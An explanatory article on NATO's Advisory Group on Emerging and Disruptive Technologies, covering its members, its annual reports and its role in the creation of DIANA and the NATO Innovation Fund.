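# The NATO Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies: members, reports and influence

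## What is the Advisory Group, who has sat on it, and where does it stand within NATO?

The NATO Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies is a panel of twelve outside experts that Jens Stoltenberg, then Secretary General of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), created in July 2020. NATO is a military alliance of North American and European countries. It uses the term "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs) for new technologies, such as artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing, that it expects to change defence. The first group served from 2020 to 2022 under Deeph Chana, a physicist at Imperial College London. A second group of twelve began a two-year term in autumn 2022. The group only gives advice, and NATO's member countries, which it calls Allies, decide by consensus what to do with the advice.

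### Why NATO wanted outside advice

The group grew out of a meeting of NATO leaders in London in December 2019, where they agreed a roadmap for work on seven areas. NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026) lists these as data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies and space. The roadmap was meant to organise work already under way in several parts of NATO, and to let Allies think through how each technology would affect deterrence and the equipment they buy. At the same meeting, the leaders asked Stoltenberg to lead a wider reflection on the Alliance's future, which became the NATO 2030 reform agenda. He presented its priorities, including innovation, in June 2020 and named the twelve experts a month later.

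Accounts differ slightly on whose idea the group was. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Polish representative at NATO Advisory Group for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2020) traces it to a decision by NATO leaders in London. In its chronology, NATO credits Secretary General Stoltenberg and records no decision about an expert group among the London results. Most likely, the leaders ordered the work and Stoltenberg chose to get help with it from an expert group.

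It is easier to establish why he looked outside. Mircea Geoană, then Deputy Secretary General, explained the thinking to an audience of start-ups in 2021, in remarks that NATO published as a transcript. He argued that governments had once led in new technology, with their inventions filtering down to the rest of the economy, but that venture capital, start-ups and universities now drove innovation and NATO had become "a big customer". An organisation in that position needs to know people it has not usually dealt with, and its established contacts in defence ministries and arms companies might not be able to introduce them. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for digital companies whose director-general joined the first group, gave much the same reason for the appointments, saying that "non-traditional players" such as the digital industry now mattered to NATO's technological lead.

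### Appointment, mandate and the path of advice

Allied governments nominated candidates and Secretary General Stoltenberg chose among them, according to CYBERSEC, a cyber security conference whose programme committee was headed by one of the new members. Two other accounts support this. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that its minister had proposed the Polish member, Izabela Albrycht, and DIGITALEUROPE reported that Denmark had nominated Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl. Members served two-year terms, renewable once. NATO had thirty Allies at the time, so most of them had no national in the group. The published accounts do not cover how many candidates there were or how Stoltenberg weighed expertise against nationality.

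The experts were to supply outside expertise and, as NATO (2020) put it after their first meeting with its leadership, "challenge existing approaches". In the foreword to its first annual report, which NATO published in 2021, the group described its aim more practically. It would recommend action on adopting new technologies, including both long-term goals and steps NATO could take in months rather than years. This broad mandate covered how NATO itself works as well as the technologies. The group can therefore tell NATO that its hiring or its way of funding companies is the obstacle, which a purely scientific committee would have less occasion to do.

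The group's main point of contact is the Innovation Board, a body of senior civilian and military leaders from across NATO, which Geoană chaired at Stoltenberg's request. The Board coordinates innovation work and looks for obstacles to it. It first met the group on 28 September 2020, less than three months after the experts were appointed, and they already had recommendations to present. The first group did not meet the Board in person or visit headquarters as a group until November 2021, well over halfway through its term. In the foreword to the group's second annual report (NATO, 2021), Chana blamed pandemic travel restrictions for the delay.

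The group's recommendations go through several stages before they can become NATO policy. After the September 2020 meeting, NATO said its International Staff, the civil servants at headquarters in Brussels, would take the proposals forward in close consultation with the experts. The staff turn an idea into a draft policy. National delegations then negotiate the text in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's principal political decision-making body, on which every Ally sits. Finally, ministers or heads of government endorse it. In his 2021 remarks, Geoană said the Council was then debating the documents that leaders would adopt at their June summit.

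The group has no vote at any point on this path. The Innovation Board cannot commit the Allies to anything either, and NATO classes it as an internal structure, separate from the committees on which Allies have representatives. The public record contains the group's annual reports and the policies that ministers endorsed, but little of the staff drafting and national bargaining in between, when a proposal can change a good deal or incorporate ideas from several other sources.

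The group's secretariat was in the Innovation Unit of NATO's Emerging Security Challenges Division, a department of the International Staff. This put the experts close to officials who could use their advice, but also made them dependent on those officials for access and practical support. NATO has since reorganised, and by October 2025 Dr. Megan Edwards was leading policy work on EDTs in the Defence Industry, Innovation and Armaments Division, according to *Biography Dr. Megan Edwards* (2025).

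### The first group, 2020–2022

NATO published biographies of all twelve members, but these do not include the nominating countries. The countries in the table are inferred by matching the biographies with the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of the twelve countries. Only the Polish and Danish nominations are directly confirmed. Most of the other matches are obvious from the member's employer. The least obvious is Mark Mattingley-Scott, who earned his degrees at Durham in England but ran IBM's quantum business for Germany, Austria and Switzerland and taught at two German universities. Because Chana is the British member, the table lists Mattingley-Scott under Germany.

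| Member | Post on appointment | Field | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeph Chana (chair) | Co-director of the Institute for Security Science and Technology, Imperial College London | Security risk, machine learning in cyber security | United Kingdom |
| Izabela Albrycht | Chair of the Kosciuszko Institute, a think tank | Cyber security and digital policy | Poland |
| Galia Angelova | Director of the computing institute of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences | Natural language processing, AI | Bulgaria |
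| Bruno Bellier | Head of strategy and defence technologies, French Defence Innovation Agency | Research policy, chemical and biological defence | France |
| Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl | Director-general of DIGITALEUROPE | Digital industry and policy | Denmark |
| Deborah Frincke | Associate laboratory director, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Cyber security, national security research | United States |
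| Héctor Guerrero | Senior researcher, Spanish Ministry of Defence; head of strategic alliances, IMDEA Nanociencia | Optics, space sensors, nanotechnology | Spain |
| Kash Khorasani | Professor, Concordia University, Montreal | Control of autonomous systems | Canada |
| Mark Mattingley-Scott | Principal at IBM | Quantum computing, data analytics | Germany |
| Mart Noorma | Science and development director, Milrem Robotics; professor, University of Tartu | Military robotics, space technology | Estonia |
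| Silvija Seres | Investor and company board member | Algorithms, search technology, investment | Norway |
| Angelo Volpi | Liaison office in Brussels, National Research Council of Italy | Laser diagnostics, rocket propellants | Italy |

Several members changed jobs during the term, as the biographies in the second annual report show. Frincke moved from Oak Ridge to Sandia, another American national laboratory, where she managed work for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Mattingley-Scott left IBM to run the European business of Quantum Brilliance, a quantum computing company. Albrycht stopped chairing the Kosciuszko Institute in 2021, and that December she joined a group advising the Polish president on security and defence.

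### How independent were the members?

NATO introduced the group's members as twelve experts "from the private sector and academia", but the accompanying biographies show that four of them had held a government post or worked at a government laboratory. Bellier was an official of the French defence innovation agency and managed its contracts for early-stage research. Guerrero had been a researcher at the Spanish defence ministry since 2003. Frincke worked at a US Department of Energy laboratory after nine years at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. Volpi worked for a national research council, which could count as academia, but he was also the Italian government's expert on a European Defence Agency panel.

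The members from the private sector had interests of their own. Noorma's company, Milrem Robotics, makes unmanned ground vehicles for military and civilian use, and Allied armed forces are natural customers. Seres managed an investment fund, and a later Telenor profile, *Silvija Seres*, describes her as an investor in several technology companies. Bonefeld-Dahl ran DIGITALEUROPE, an association that represented more than 36,000 digital companies. Albrycht sat on its executive board, so two of the group's twelve seats went to people from the same association. Albrycht also sat on the supervisory board of Poland's largest information and communications technology company.

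None of this amounts to misconduct, and nothing in the published record suggests any. It would be hard to find twelve people who know how armed forces adopt new technology and have no tie to a ministry, laboratory or company. NATO had looked for people who had led research, written policy on EDTs and managed innovation programmes. A French official who runs research contracts fits that description better than most professors do, and also knows from experience where the existing approaches fail.

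The members were independent of NATO's staff, but less clearly independent of the governments that nominated them, some of which also employed them, or of the industries that stood to gain if NATO spent more on new technology and dealt more with private firms. When such a group recommends closer ties with the private sector, the advice may well be right, but it is also predictable. The second annual report gives the members' biographies but no declaration of interests to help readers judge the advice.

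Security Today's *STKS Speakers 2023* (2023) introduced Chana as the group's founding chair and a science adviser to the British defence ministry who had recently moved from Imperial to the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), the NATO start-up programme that his group had advocated. The move is not surprising, because such expertise is scarce, but it means that his later judgements of DIANA are those of an insider.

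### The second group

NATO appointed the second group in autumn 2022. Its members came from Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, France, Greece, Lithuania, Norway, Poland, Romania, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to NATO's *Collaboration drives Innovation* (2022). Eight of those countries had also had a member in the first group. Bulgaria, Canada, Germany and Italy, the last three among the Alliance's larger economies, no longer had one. The rules allowed a second term, so some individuals may have stayed on, but NATO did not name the members or a chair in its announcement. Without the biographies that NATO published for every member in 2020, the second group's independence cannot be examined in the same way as the first's.

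The announcement lists fields: quantum technologies, biotechnologies, entrepreneurship, venture capital and responsible innovation. This list puts more weight on building and financing companies than the first group's biographies did, which suits the task NATO added of supporting DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund, a EUR 1 billion venture capital fund. NATO also changed its description of the members to say they came from "industry, government and academia", although this would have fitted the first group too.

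The second group held its first meeting in Brussels on 24 October 2022 and attended the Innovation Board as part of its launch. A two-year term from that autumn would have ended in autumn 2024, but it is unclear what happened then. An undated Allied Command Transformation page, NATO's *Digital transformation*, describes the group in the present tense, while NATO's overview of innovation work, updated in November 2026, mentions the group only in the historical timeline.

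### Other NATO bodies with similar tasks

NATO had plenty of technical advice before 2020. The largest source is the Science and Technology Organization (STO), a network of more than 6,000 scientists who do research for the Alliance and its partners. The Chief Scientist chairs its board and is the senior scientific adviser to NATO's leadership. Steen Søndergaard of Denmark has held the post since 1 July 2025, according to NATO's *Mr Steen Søndergaard* (2025). Roughly, the STO studies what a technology can do, while the Advisory Group's role was to advise NATO on how to find, pay for and adopt it.

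Industry also advised NATO through the NATO Industrial Advisory Group, in which senior industrialists from Allied countries advise the national armaments directors, the officials responsible for cooperation on weapons and equipment. According to the Romanian publication RO.A&D (2022), its work includes advice on how governments and companies can cooperate on armaments. The Advisory Group, by contrast, was supposed to bring in people from outside the traditional defence market. The separation was incomplete, since Noorma led study groups for both the Industrial Advisory Group and the STO, and represented Estonia on an STO panel, before and while he served as an "external" expert.

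Allied Command Transformation, based in Norfolk, Virginia, is one of NATO's strategic military commands and leads the adaptation of Allied forces. Unlike the Advisory Group, it has staff and a place in the chain of command. The group's experts were to deal with its commander and the Chief Scientist, among others.

The Advisory Group is most easily confused with the NATO 2030 Reflection Group, because Stoltenberg appointed both within a few months and wanted recommendations from both. He announced the Reflection Group on 31 March 2020. Its ten members included former foreign ministers of France and Poland, and its co-chairs were Thomas de Maizière, a former German defence minister, and Wess Mitchell, a former American diplomat. Camille-Cerise Gessant reported in *Mr Stoltenberg announces appointment of group of experts* that its remit was political, covering unity among Allies, consultation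 between them, and NATO's political role.

A newer body, the Pool of Experts, comes closer to the Advisory Group's work. Bryan Wells, then Chief Scientist, proposed it in November 2024 to help his office answer a growing number of requests from headquarters. The office once had two days to tell the Secretary General's staff which scientific trends might affect policy over the following six to nine months. The Pool started in 2025. In a call for new members, NATO (2026) asked for specialists in eight areas, including hypersonics, synthetic biology, cognitive warfare and nuclear deterrence.

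The Pool does resemble the Advisory Group. Allied governments nominate its experts too, a senior NATO official confirms them, and they may come from universities and companies. They may be asked to help a committee of national representatives understand the implications of EDTs, which is close to how the Polish foreign ministry described the Advisory Group's job in 2020. But they work differently. Each expert serves for three years, working about five days a year on average at a daily rate tied to NATO salaries, and must hold a clearance for secret material. They write short papers, brief senior leaders or take part in war games when the Chief Scientist asks, and their governments keep control of their time. They do not produce a collective opinion or an annual report.

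The Pool can therefore take over one part of the Advisory Group's role, explaining technologies to decision-makers, but it has no mandate to criticise how NATO organises innovation. The only reason given in the terms of reference for creating the Pool is the Chief Scientist's workload, and the Advisory Group is not mentioned. The timing might still suggest a replacement, because Wells made his proposal within weeks of when the second group's term was due to end.

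## What did the group's reports recommend, and what has it published since?

The Advisory Group has published only two reports, both annual and both by the first group. In the first, which covers 2020 and came out on 1 March 2021, the experts argued that NATO had to change how it finds, pays for and understands new technology. They delivered the second, covering 2021, in April 2022. By then Allied leaders had agreed to set up DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund, so a large part of the report is about how to run them. The rest is about NATO's staff and the purpose of defence technology.

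### The first report

The experts began with values, and wanted NATO to make sure that EDTs sustain peace and prosperity in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which set targets on matters such as poverty, health and climate. Chana explained the reasoning to Swinscow-Hall in *NATO should be a global driver of a values-based innovation agenda*, an article published by Imperial College London. He said that a society's aims decide which technologies people develop, so it is sensible to steer technology towards limiting the harm of conflict in the short term and removing the motives for it in the long term. He added that neither was possible without political agreement between states.

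Deputy Secretary General Geoană took up the phrase within three weeks. In a speech to the CYBERSEC conference on 18 March, he said that the Alliance should be the global driver of a values-based approach to defence innovation (NATO, 2021). He meant something more competitive by the phrase than the experts did, who had tied their values to UN goals that China and Russia had also adopted. Geoană wanted freedom, democracy and the rule of law to shape global rules, rather than "those who seek to undermine them".

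The group then identified five areas that NATO needed to understand. One was a set of technology domains: AI and machine learning, quantum technology, data security, computing-enabled hardware, and biological and synthetic materials. These domains have no heading for hypersonic technologies, which matter mainly as weapons and were on NATO's own 2019 list.

Another area was the social setting in which people use these technologies. The group expected cyber-physical systems, in which computers act directly on the physical world, to become more common, and people to work more closely with increasingly autonomous machines. It thought problems of privacy and data security would grow at the same time.

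In its most original argument, the group listed data alongside water and energy as a resource countries might fight over. If some regions pool their data and others cannot, the others fall into "data poverty". Collecting data without consent makes exploitation easier, and whoever can analyse the data also gains an advantage in securing ordinary resources, which widens the gap. The group thought these conditions would probably lead to digital and physical conflicts over data. Its concern was access, since data cannot run out as water can. The group also counted people trained in "STEM-B" (science, technology, engineering, mathematics and business) as a strategic resource that Allies should develop at home and attract from abroad.

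One area was devoted to space. The group wanted NATO to demonstrate a values-led approach there and to use space for the UN goals instead of "perpetuating archaic conflict narratives". This was a lot to ask of NATO, because Allied leaders had declared space an operational domain in December 2019, alongside land, sea, air and cyberspace, according to the timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026).

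Finally, the group wanted NATO itself to become more agile and to tolerate "controlled failure", meaning trials small enough that NATO can accept some failures and learn from them. Public bodies find this hard because auditors and parliaments notice a failed project more easily than a missed opportunity.

### Four pathways for NATO

The group's recommendations followed four pathways: wider technical literacy, a network of innovation centres, faster and more flexible financing, and an innovation ecosystem built with industry and academia. The group also suggested a research agency and an investment bank.

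Chana said the work on literacy involved bringing together NATO's existing experts, taking an active part in research, and making NATO a place where talented people want to work. This work matters in practice because an official who cannot judge a technical proposal has to rely on the company selling it.

The group's advice on financing was largely about small companies. A big arms manufacturer can wait two years for a contract because it has other paying customers and staff who do little except prepare bids. A start-up may have enough cash for one year. If a decision takes longer, it has to find another customer or close, and NATO is left to choose among the companies that could afford to wait, which may not have the best technology. The group therefore wanted financing that small and medium-sized firms could use alongside NATO's traditional suppliers.

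The proposed ecosystem is based on the "triple helix", meaning cooperation between industry, government and academia. Universities supply research and trained people, companies turn the research into products, and governments pay for early work and buy some of the results. Geoană used the term at an industry conference in autumn 2021, in remarks that NATO published, and suggested adding the thirty Allies as a fourth strand. The addition makes sense because a national innovation agency deals with one government, whereas NATO has to bring in thirty, each with its own rules for buying equipment.

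NATO repeated the argument about values when it announced the report, but the comment it published from David van Weel, then Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, stressed that the Alliance needed to "win the technological adoption race". The experts and officials agreed that NATO should work with start-ups and universities, though for slightly different reasons.

### The "holistic defence pivot" and a new meaning for dual-use

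A year later, the group took its argument about values much further. Its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) begins with a theory of how technology affects security. Networks connect people, machines and services ever more closely. This draws people's attention to shared dangers such as climate change, but it also spreads disinformation, which makes politics more volatile. As technology reaches new places, they may become less stable.

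The group concluded that NATO had to plan for two timescales. In the short term, volatility would keep causing wars. In the long term, the task was to reduce global insecurity, a problem for which nobody was clearly responsible. Strategies focused on preparing for and fighting wars therefore needed to shift towards making wars less likely, with funding for the science and technology that could help. The group called this shift an "EDT-motivated holistic defence pivot".

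The term "dual-use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military uses, but the group applied it to innovations that serve NATO's tactical purposes and also help to solve global insecurity.

The group's own example was technology that improves a navy's ability to fight and also helps against human trafficking or illegal fishing. A sensor that picks out small boats not broadcasting their position would qualify, because a navy could use it to spot an attacker and a coast guard could use it to find traffickers or a trawler in protected waters. The group wanted DIANA to give priority to solutions of this kind. The sensor would also be dual-use in the ordinary sense, but some technologies meet only the ordinary definition. A drone that delivers parcels and can also find targets for artillery has a civilian and a military use, but it would fail the group's test because delivering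 parcels does not reduce global insecurity.

The group also had investors in mind. It expected funds to choose companies increasingly on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds, which it thought would make defence technology "in its current form" less attractive to them. A company that also helped to catch traffickers would be easier for such funds to support. More uses should also mean higher returns. In the naval example, though, the extra customers are coast guards and fisheries agencies, public bodies with their own budgets and buying rules, so the gain might be modest.

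A bigger difficulty is that almost any weapon could pass the test. NATO holds that strong defences deter war, so a manufacturer could claim that a new missile reduces insecurity. The group offered no way to tell good claims of this kind from bad ones. It did see a risk that the Fund would lose its dual-use focus over time, and asked for the Fund's aims to be published.

NATO has kept the ordinary meaning of "dual-use". In early November 2026, it defined dual-use technologies as those focused on commercial markets that also have defence and security applications. By the end of the month, it had simplified this to technologies with both military and civilian applications. Neither definition includes the group's second condition.

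### What happened to the staffing policy?

The group believed its other proposals depended on NATO attracting technically literate staff. Without them, it warned, DIANA and the Fund would not get "the oxygen they need to survive". It thought NATO had plenty of general awareness of EDTs but less technical literacy and deep expertise. In its view, the pandemic had shown how badly decision-makers with little technical background cope with scientific debates.

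The proposed remedy was a Human Capital Innovation Policy, on which the group had advised over the previous year. The policy aimed to engage with a wider range of people inside and outside NATO, develop their skills through joint training, empower them to solve NATO's problems, and make staffing part of strategic discussions. The experts also wanted NATO to accept more risk, recruit a more diverse staff, and watch how other sectors, such as finance, were handling the skills shortage.

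NATO's own staff had a large part in this work. Giedrimas Jeglinskas, then Assistant Secretary General for Executive Management, presented a "Human Capital Innovation Concept" in the December 2021 issue of *NITECH*, the magazine of the NATO Communications and Information Agency. Its four aims are almost the same, with "enable" in place of "empower". Jeglinskas said the International Staff had recently introduced the concept, and did not mention the Advisory Group. The experts called their advice a contribution to a wider effort, and Geoană said in his conference remarks that the Innovation Board had discussed the policy with them. It is unclear who first thought of the four aims.

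The group feared that the policy would remain a "theoretical white paper, which is much admired, but not yet actioned". To prevent this, it suggested a second external advisory group, on human capital, which could choose the first actions and work out how to measure progress. It said the members should include organisations that had improved how they manage people, not just famous names. The suggestion is a little odd as a remedy for inaction, because the new group could only advise.

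NATO does not appear to have published the policy or convened the second group. There is some evidence of early use. In the same issue of *NITECH*, an interview with Céline Shakouri-Dias, then acting head of talent management at headquarters, linked her team's training plans to Jeglinskas's concept. There is little later evidence. NATO's timeline mentions the policy only as a subject of the group's second report, although a staffing policy might not appear there anyway. A later NATO job advertisement was for someone to help carry out a "new HR Strategy" and an action plan on diversity, inclusion and accessibility. These may include some of the earlier ideas, or they may have been developed independently.

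The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, has criticised NATO for a hiring process that can take six months or longer and favours insiders. It pointed to practical alternatives in the American Defense Digital Service, which hired technical experts for short "tours of duty" outside the normal civil service, and in British ministries, which brought in specialists on secondment. The group's second report contains nothing as specific as a limit on how long NATO should take to fill a post.

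### How specific was the advice?

The group was most specific about DIANA, the accelerator whose charter it had worked on. It described regional offices on both sides of the Atlantic and links to existing test centres. It was much vaguer about results, and its suggested measures of success left the targets blank, for example "x number of innovators have secured further investment". This was reasonable, because DIANA had no managers yet and the group wanted them to set the targets.

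The group's choice of measures is harder to defend, because several count activity, such as how many innovators have used a test centre. A high number would not show that any armed force had better equipment. Contracts with defence agencies would be a better sign, but the group listed them as one measure among several.

The second report also contains no costs or timetable, and it sets few priorities for NATO beyond the preference for its own kind of dual-use technology. NATO's and Imperial's summaries of the first report give no costs or dates for the four pathways either. The group's twelve members had other jobs and were perhaps badly placed to cost their proposals. But national delegations argue about money and deadlines, so the group left the hardest part of the work to NATO's staff and the Allies.

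### After the invasion of Ukraine

The group delivered its second report about two months after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, but the report mentions neither country. Most of it was probably written earlier, since Chana's foreword refers to a visit to headquarters in "November this year", meaning 2021. The text was updated later, as it lists 21 Allies as signed up to the Fund, whereas only 17 had signed up in October 2021. NATO says the other four joined over the following months, so the last changes could have come before or after the invasion.

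NATO's later plans emphasize speed much more. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, Allied leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which aims to bring new technological products into Allied armed forces within 24 months. It calls for Allies to speed up their national buying procedures and accept more risk. It also provides for NATO standards of approval, so that buyers can trust products that have already passed a test.

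The Innovation Scale-Up Package followed at the Ankara summit in July 2026 and deals with quantity. NATO now publishes a combined statement of what Allies need, appeals to private investors for finance, and has set up a scheme, the NATO Engine, to help companies get access to factories, particularly civilian ones. At the same summit, Allies announced an initiative to invest more than USD 40 billion in defences against drones over five years.

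The group had anticipated part of this. It wanted DIANA to act as "a rapid adoption service" that would take technology from concept through testing to use. Its tolerance of failure and its concern for small companies also fit the later plans well. But it set no time limit, and it said little about national defence ministries, whose buying procedures the 2025 plan tries to change. It focused on helping companies develop a product and find investors and did not discuss factories, although a war that uses up drones by the thousand also requires manufacturers that can make enough of them.

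The difference in purpose is larger. In 2021 the group wanted NATO to concentrate less on readiness for war, and NATO has since concentrated on it more. The group had not ruled out war, since it expected volatility to keep causing wars. It also warned that "short-term geopolitical shifts" might weaken the Fund's original aims, but it did not foresee how strong the case for such a shift would become. Its forecast about investors has proved the least accurate, because NATO now appeals for private capital on the ground that Allies need more defence equipment.

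The advice on people may have lasted better. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that faster procurement alone will not meet the 24-month limit. In its authors' experience, innovation in NATO forces usually stalled because people waited for permission or fell back on habit, and rarely because equipment failed. They were writing about military units, and the Advisory Group mainly about NATO's civilian organisation, but both saw culture as the obstacle.

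### The record after 2022

NATO announced that the second group would support DIANA and the Fund, and would also advise on the Alliance's approach to specific technologies and on building a culture of innovation. No annual report or statement from this group appears to be public, nor does any member's account of its work.

The best evidence that the group did something is a page on Allied Command Transformation's website, where NATO lists the group's "deliverables" for 2023 as contributions to two strategies, one on quantum technologies and one on biotechnology and human enhancement. NATO adds that the group's chair sat on DIANA's board of directors as an observer. The contributions are plausible, because the second group included experts in both fields, and Allies later approved a quantum strategy in November 2023 and a biotechnology strategy in April 2024. But without the group's texts,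 nobody outside NATO can compare its advice with the strategies. It is also unclear from the page whether the group had already delivered its contributions or was still due to.

NATO's own reports on the subject are easily mistaken for the group's because their titles are so similar. Defence ministers endorsed the first two NATO reports, making them statements of Alliance policy, while the Advisory Group's reports give only the opinion of its members.

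| Report | Author | Date | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Report 2020 | Advisory Group | March 2021 | Five areas of importance and four pathways |
| First Annual Report on Innovation and EDTs | NATO | February 2022 | Adds novel materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion, to the list of EDTs |
| Annual Report 2021 | Advisory Group | April 2022 | DIANA, the Fund and staffing |
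| Second Annual Report on Innovation and EDTs | NATO | February 2023 | Adds next-generation communications networks and drops data as a separate area |
| 2024 EDT Annual Report | NATO | July 2024 | Sets the direction for the Rapid Adoption Action Plan |

It is uncertain whether the Advisory Group still exists. The Allied Command Transformation page, though written in the present tense, does not establish the group's status in 2026, because the latest event it mentions dates from June 2023 and it describes the Fund's first investments as still to come.

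The group's absence from the innovation bodies in NATO's current overview is also weak evidence that it has ended, because the overview is selective. It leaves out the NATO Industrial Advisory Group too, and its timeline omits the second group's appointment in 2022. The group may have lapsed when its two-year term ended, or it may have continued to advise in private. NATO does not appear to have announced either a third group or the end of the second.

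## Did the group's advice lead to DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund?

The group's advice probably helped produce both bodies, but other people were working on similar ideas before the group published anything. In March 2021 the group proposed a research agency and an investment bank. Three months later, Allied leaders agreed on two less ambitious bodies: DIANA, an accelerator for start-ups, and the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund.

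### An agency and a bank

The group called its proposed agency the NATO Advanced Technology Project Agency and modelled it on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays universities and companies to attempt research that the armed services would find too risky. According to C4ISRNET (2021), the group wanted to build the agency out of existing capabilities and centres of excellence. The agency would invest in breakthrough projects and work with NATO and national bodies to coordinate and manage NATO's innovation work as a whole. The coordinating role was probably harder to win support for, because Allied Command Transformation, the STO and the headquarters staff each ran some of that work and stood to lose control of it.

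The NATO Investment Bank would start with support from member countries and offer subsidies, grants, prizes and seed capital (the first money a new company raises). Its own "values-based venture capital fund" would invest in technology companies. The bank would own shares, products and intellectual property, and could sell licences. In principle, income from one successful technology could help pay for the next.

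David van Weel, the NATO official responsible for the subject, responded in an interview on 4 March, three days after the report came out. He called the proposals "bold ideas" and said NATO would definitely take them into account, but that it also had to consider its existing structures and the wishes of its 30 members. Both reservations were serious, because the agency would have overlapped with existing NATO bodies and a common bank would have required thirty governments to agree on how much each would pay. He promised a view before the summer on how NATO would work with universities and start-up accelerators.

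### What leaders agreed in June 2021

In NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021), leaders promised to launch a "civil-military" accelerator and to establish a fund through which "Allies who so wish" could support start-ups. NATO decides by consensus, and this wording let a government approve the Fund without paying into it, as the United States did. Sifted, a publication about European start-ups, reported in 2022 that 22 of the 30 Allies were backing the Fund without the United States. Ollie Lewis, co-founder of a British defence software company, told Sifted that people had at first been disappointed by the American absence, but that he still expected the Fund to be "jet fuel" for European start-ups.

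The group recommended an agency and a bank, and leaders at the summit adopted parts of each proposal. *Emerging disruptive technologies*, a paper from the British think tank Council on Geostrategy, overstates this by saying that the leaders approved the recommendations.

| Proposed in March 2021 | What Allies set up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An agency investing in breakthrough projects | DIANA, which runs competitions and supports the winners | Reduced |
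| An agency managing NATO's innovation work | No new manager; the Innovation Board still coordinates | Dropped |
| Use of existing centres | A network of accelerator sites and test centres | Kept |
| A bank offering grants and prizes | No bank; DIANA gives grants | Reduced |
| A venture fund inside the bank | A separate fund, which Allies may join or not | Kept in a different form |
| Ownership and licensing of technology | A fund that buys shares in companies and invests in other funds | Apparently dropped |

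### How DIANA works

DIANA publishes a defence or security problem as a "challenge", and companies and researchers propose technologies that could solve it and also have civilian uses. DIANA admits those with the most promising proposals to its accelerator programme, where they receive grants and learn what armed forces need. Accelerator sites run the programme locally, and companies can try out their products at test centres. After the programme, the companies still have to find investors and customers.

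DIANA has a more modest task than DARPA, which can commission research that nobody else is doing. DIANA mostly chooses among technologies that others have already begun to develop. This approach costs less and may produce results sooner, but it is less likely to create an entirely new field of technology.

Allied foreign ministers endorsed DIANA's charter in April 2022. Its first regional office opened in March 2023 at Imperial College London, Chana's university. The group's second report had mentioned regional offices on both sides of the Atlantic but named no cities. DIANA launched three pilot challenges in June 2023. It chose 44 companies from over 1,300 applicants that November, and 150 companies for 2026.

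DIANA's network has also grown. In March 2024, NATO announced an increase from 11 accelerator sites to 23 and from 90 test centres to 182, across 28 Allied countries. Spreading them this widely makes political sense because every Allied government wants a share, but a start-up needs only one or two suitable test centres. NATO's overview of its innovation work gives these totals and the size of the first intake. It doesn't give a total for the contracts that DIANA's companies have won from armed forces, so it is harder for outsiders to judge DIANA's usefulness than its growth.

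### How the Fund works

The Fund is a venture capital firm whose investors are governments. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, knowing that many will fail and hoping that a few will earn enough to cover the losses. The governments are limited partners, so they provide money but do not choose the companies. About half of them invest through defence ministries and most of the rest through state-backed funds, according to Sifted's *Inside the unravelling of the €1bn NATO Innovation Fund* (2025). The Fund is in Luxembourg and its management company is in the Netherlands. A Dutch foundation oversees both.

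Governments first committed money to the NATO Innovation Fund, then hired a board, and finally voted on the partners, the professionals who would do the investing. In an ordinary venture capital firm, the partners choose each other and then look for investors. The Fund's partners receive a share of its profits, as is normal in venture capital, but do not own a stake in the Fund.

The partners can buy shares in a start-up directly or put money into another venture fund, which then chooses the companies. Investing through other funds helps them reach very young companies in places they do not know well. The NATO Innovation Fund's first announced investments included four such funds: Alpine Space Ventures, OTB Ventures, Join Capital and Vsquared Ventures. Its direct investments include Isar Aerospace, a German rocket company, and ARX Robotics, a German maker of unmanned ground vehicles. In September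 2026 it co-led an EUR 11 million investment in Terasi, a Swedish defence technology company (Tech.eu, *NATO Innovation Fund co-leads €11M investment in Swedish defence tech outfit Terasi*, 2026).

By June 2025 the Fund had made more than 16 deals. A year later it reported on its website, in *Twenty-four NATO Allies. One mission*, that it had made more than 30 investments and attracted EUR 1.52 billion in co-investment. The group had predicted that the NATO name would reassure other investors. The co-investment figure fits this prediction but does not confirm it, because some of those investors might have invested anyway. Isar alone raised EUR 270 million in one round that the Fund joined, an amount equal to about a quarter of the Fund's entire capital.

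Finland and Sweden became the Fund's 23rd and 24th participants after they joined NATO in 2023 and 2024. Canada became the 25th, and the first in North America, on 21 November 2026, according to the Canadian Department of National Defence's *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026). The United States has still not joined. *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* (Dina, 2026) reports that Canada said in 2023 that it intended to join. The Canadian contribution brings total commitments to more than EUR 1.1 billion and allows the Fund to invest in Canadian start-ups.

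### Where did the ideas come from?

The group published its proposals three months before NATO decided to create DIANA and the fund, so they could have influenced those decisions. But Allied defence ministers had already endorsed a strategy on EDTs in February 2021, which C4ISRNET reported covered closer relationships with innovation hubs and "specific funding mechanisms". NATO had therefore set the direction before the group's report came out. The group may also have influenced that strategy, since it had presented recommendations to the Innovation Board in September 2020. NATO's timeline entry for that meeting mentions advice on priority technologies, but not an accelerator or a fund.

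The strongest evidence against the group's influence is in the same timeline, where NATO dates the beginnings of both DIANA and the Fund to June 2020, a month before Stoltenberg appointed the experts. If the date is right, the experts joined a project that was already under way. However, NATO wrote the entry with hindsight and names no document from June 2020. The phrase "begin to take shape" could mean that officials had a draft plan, or only that they wanted to do more for start-ups.

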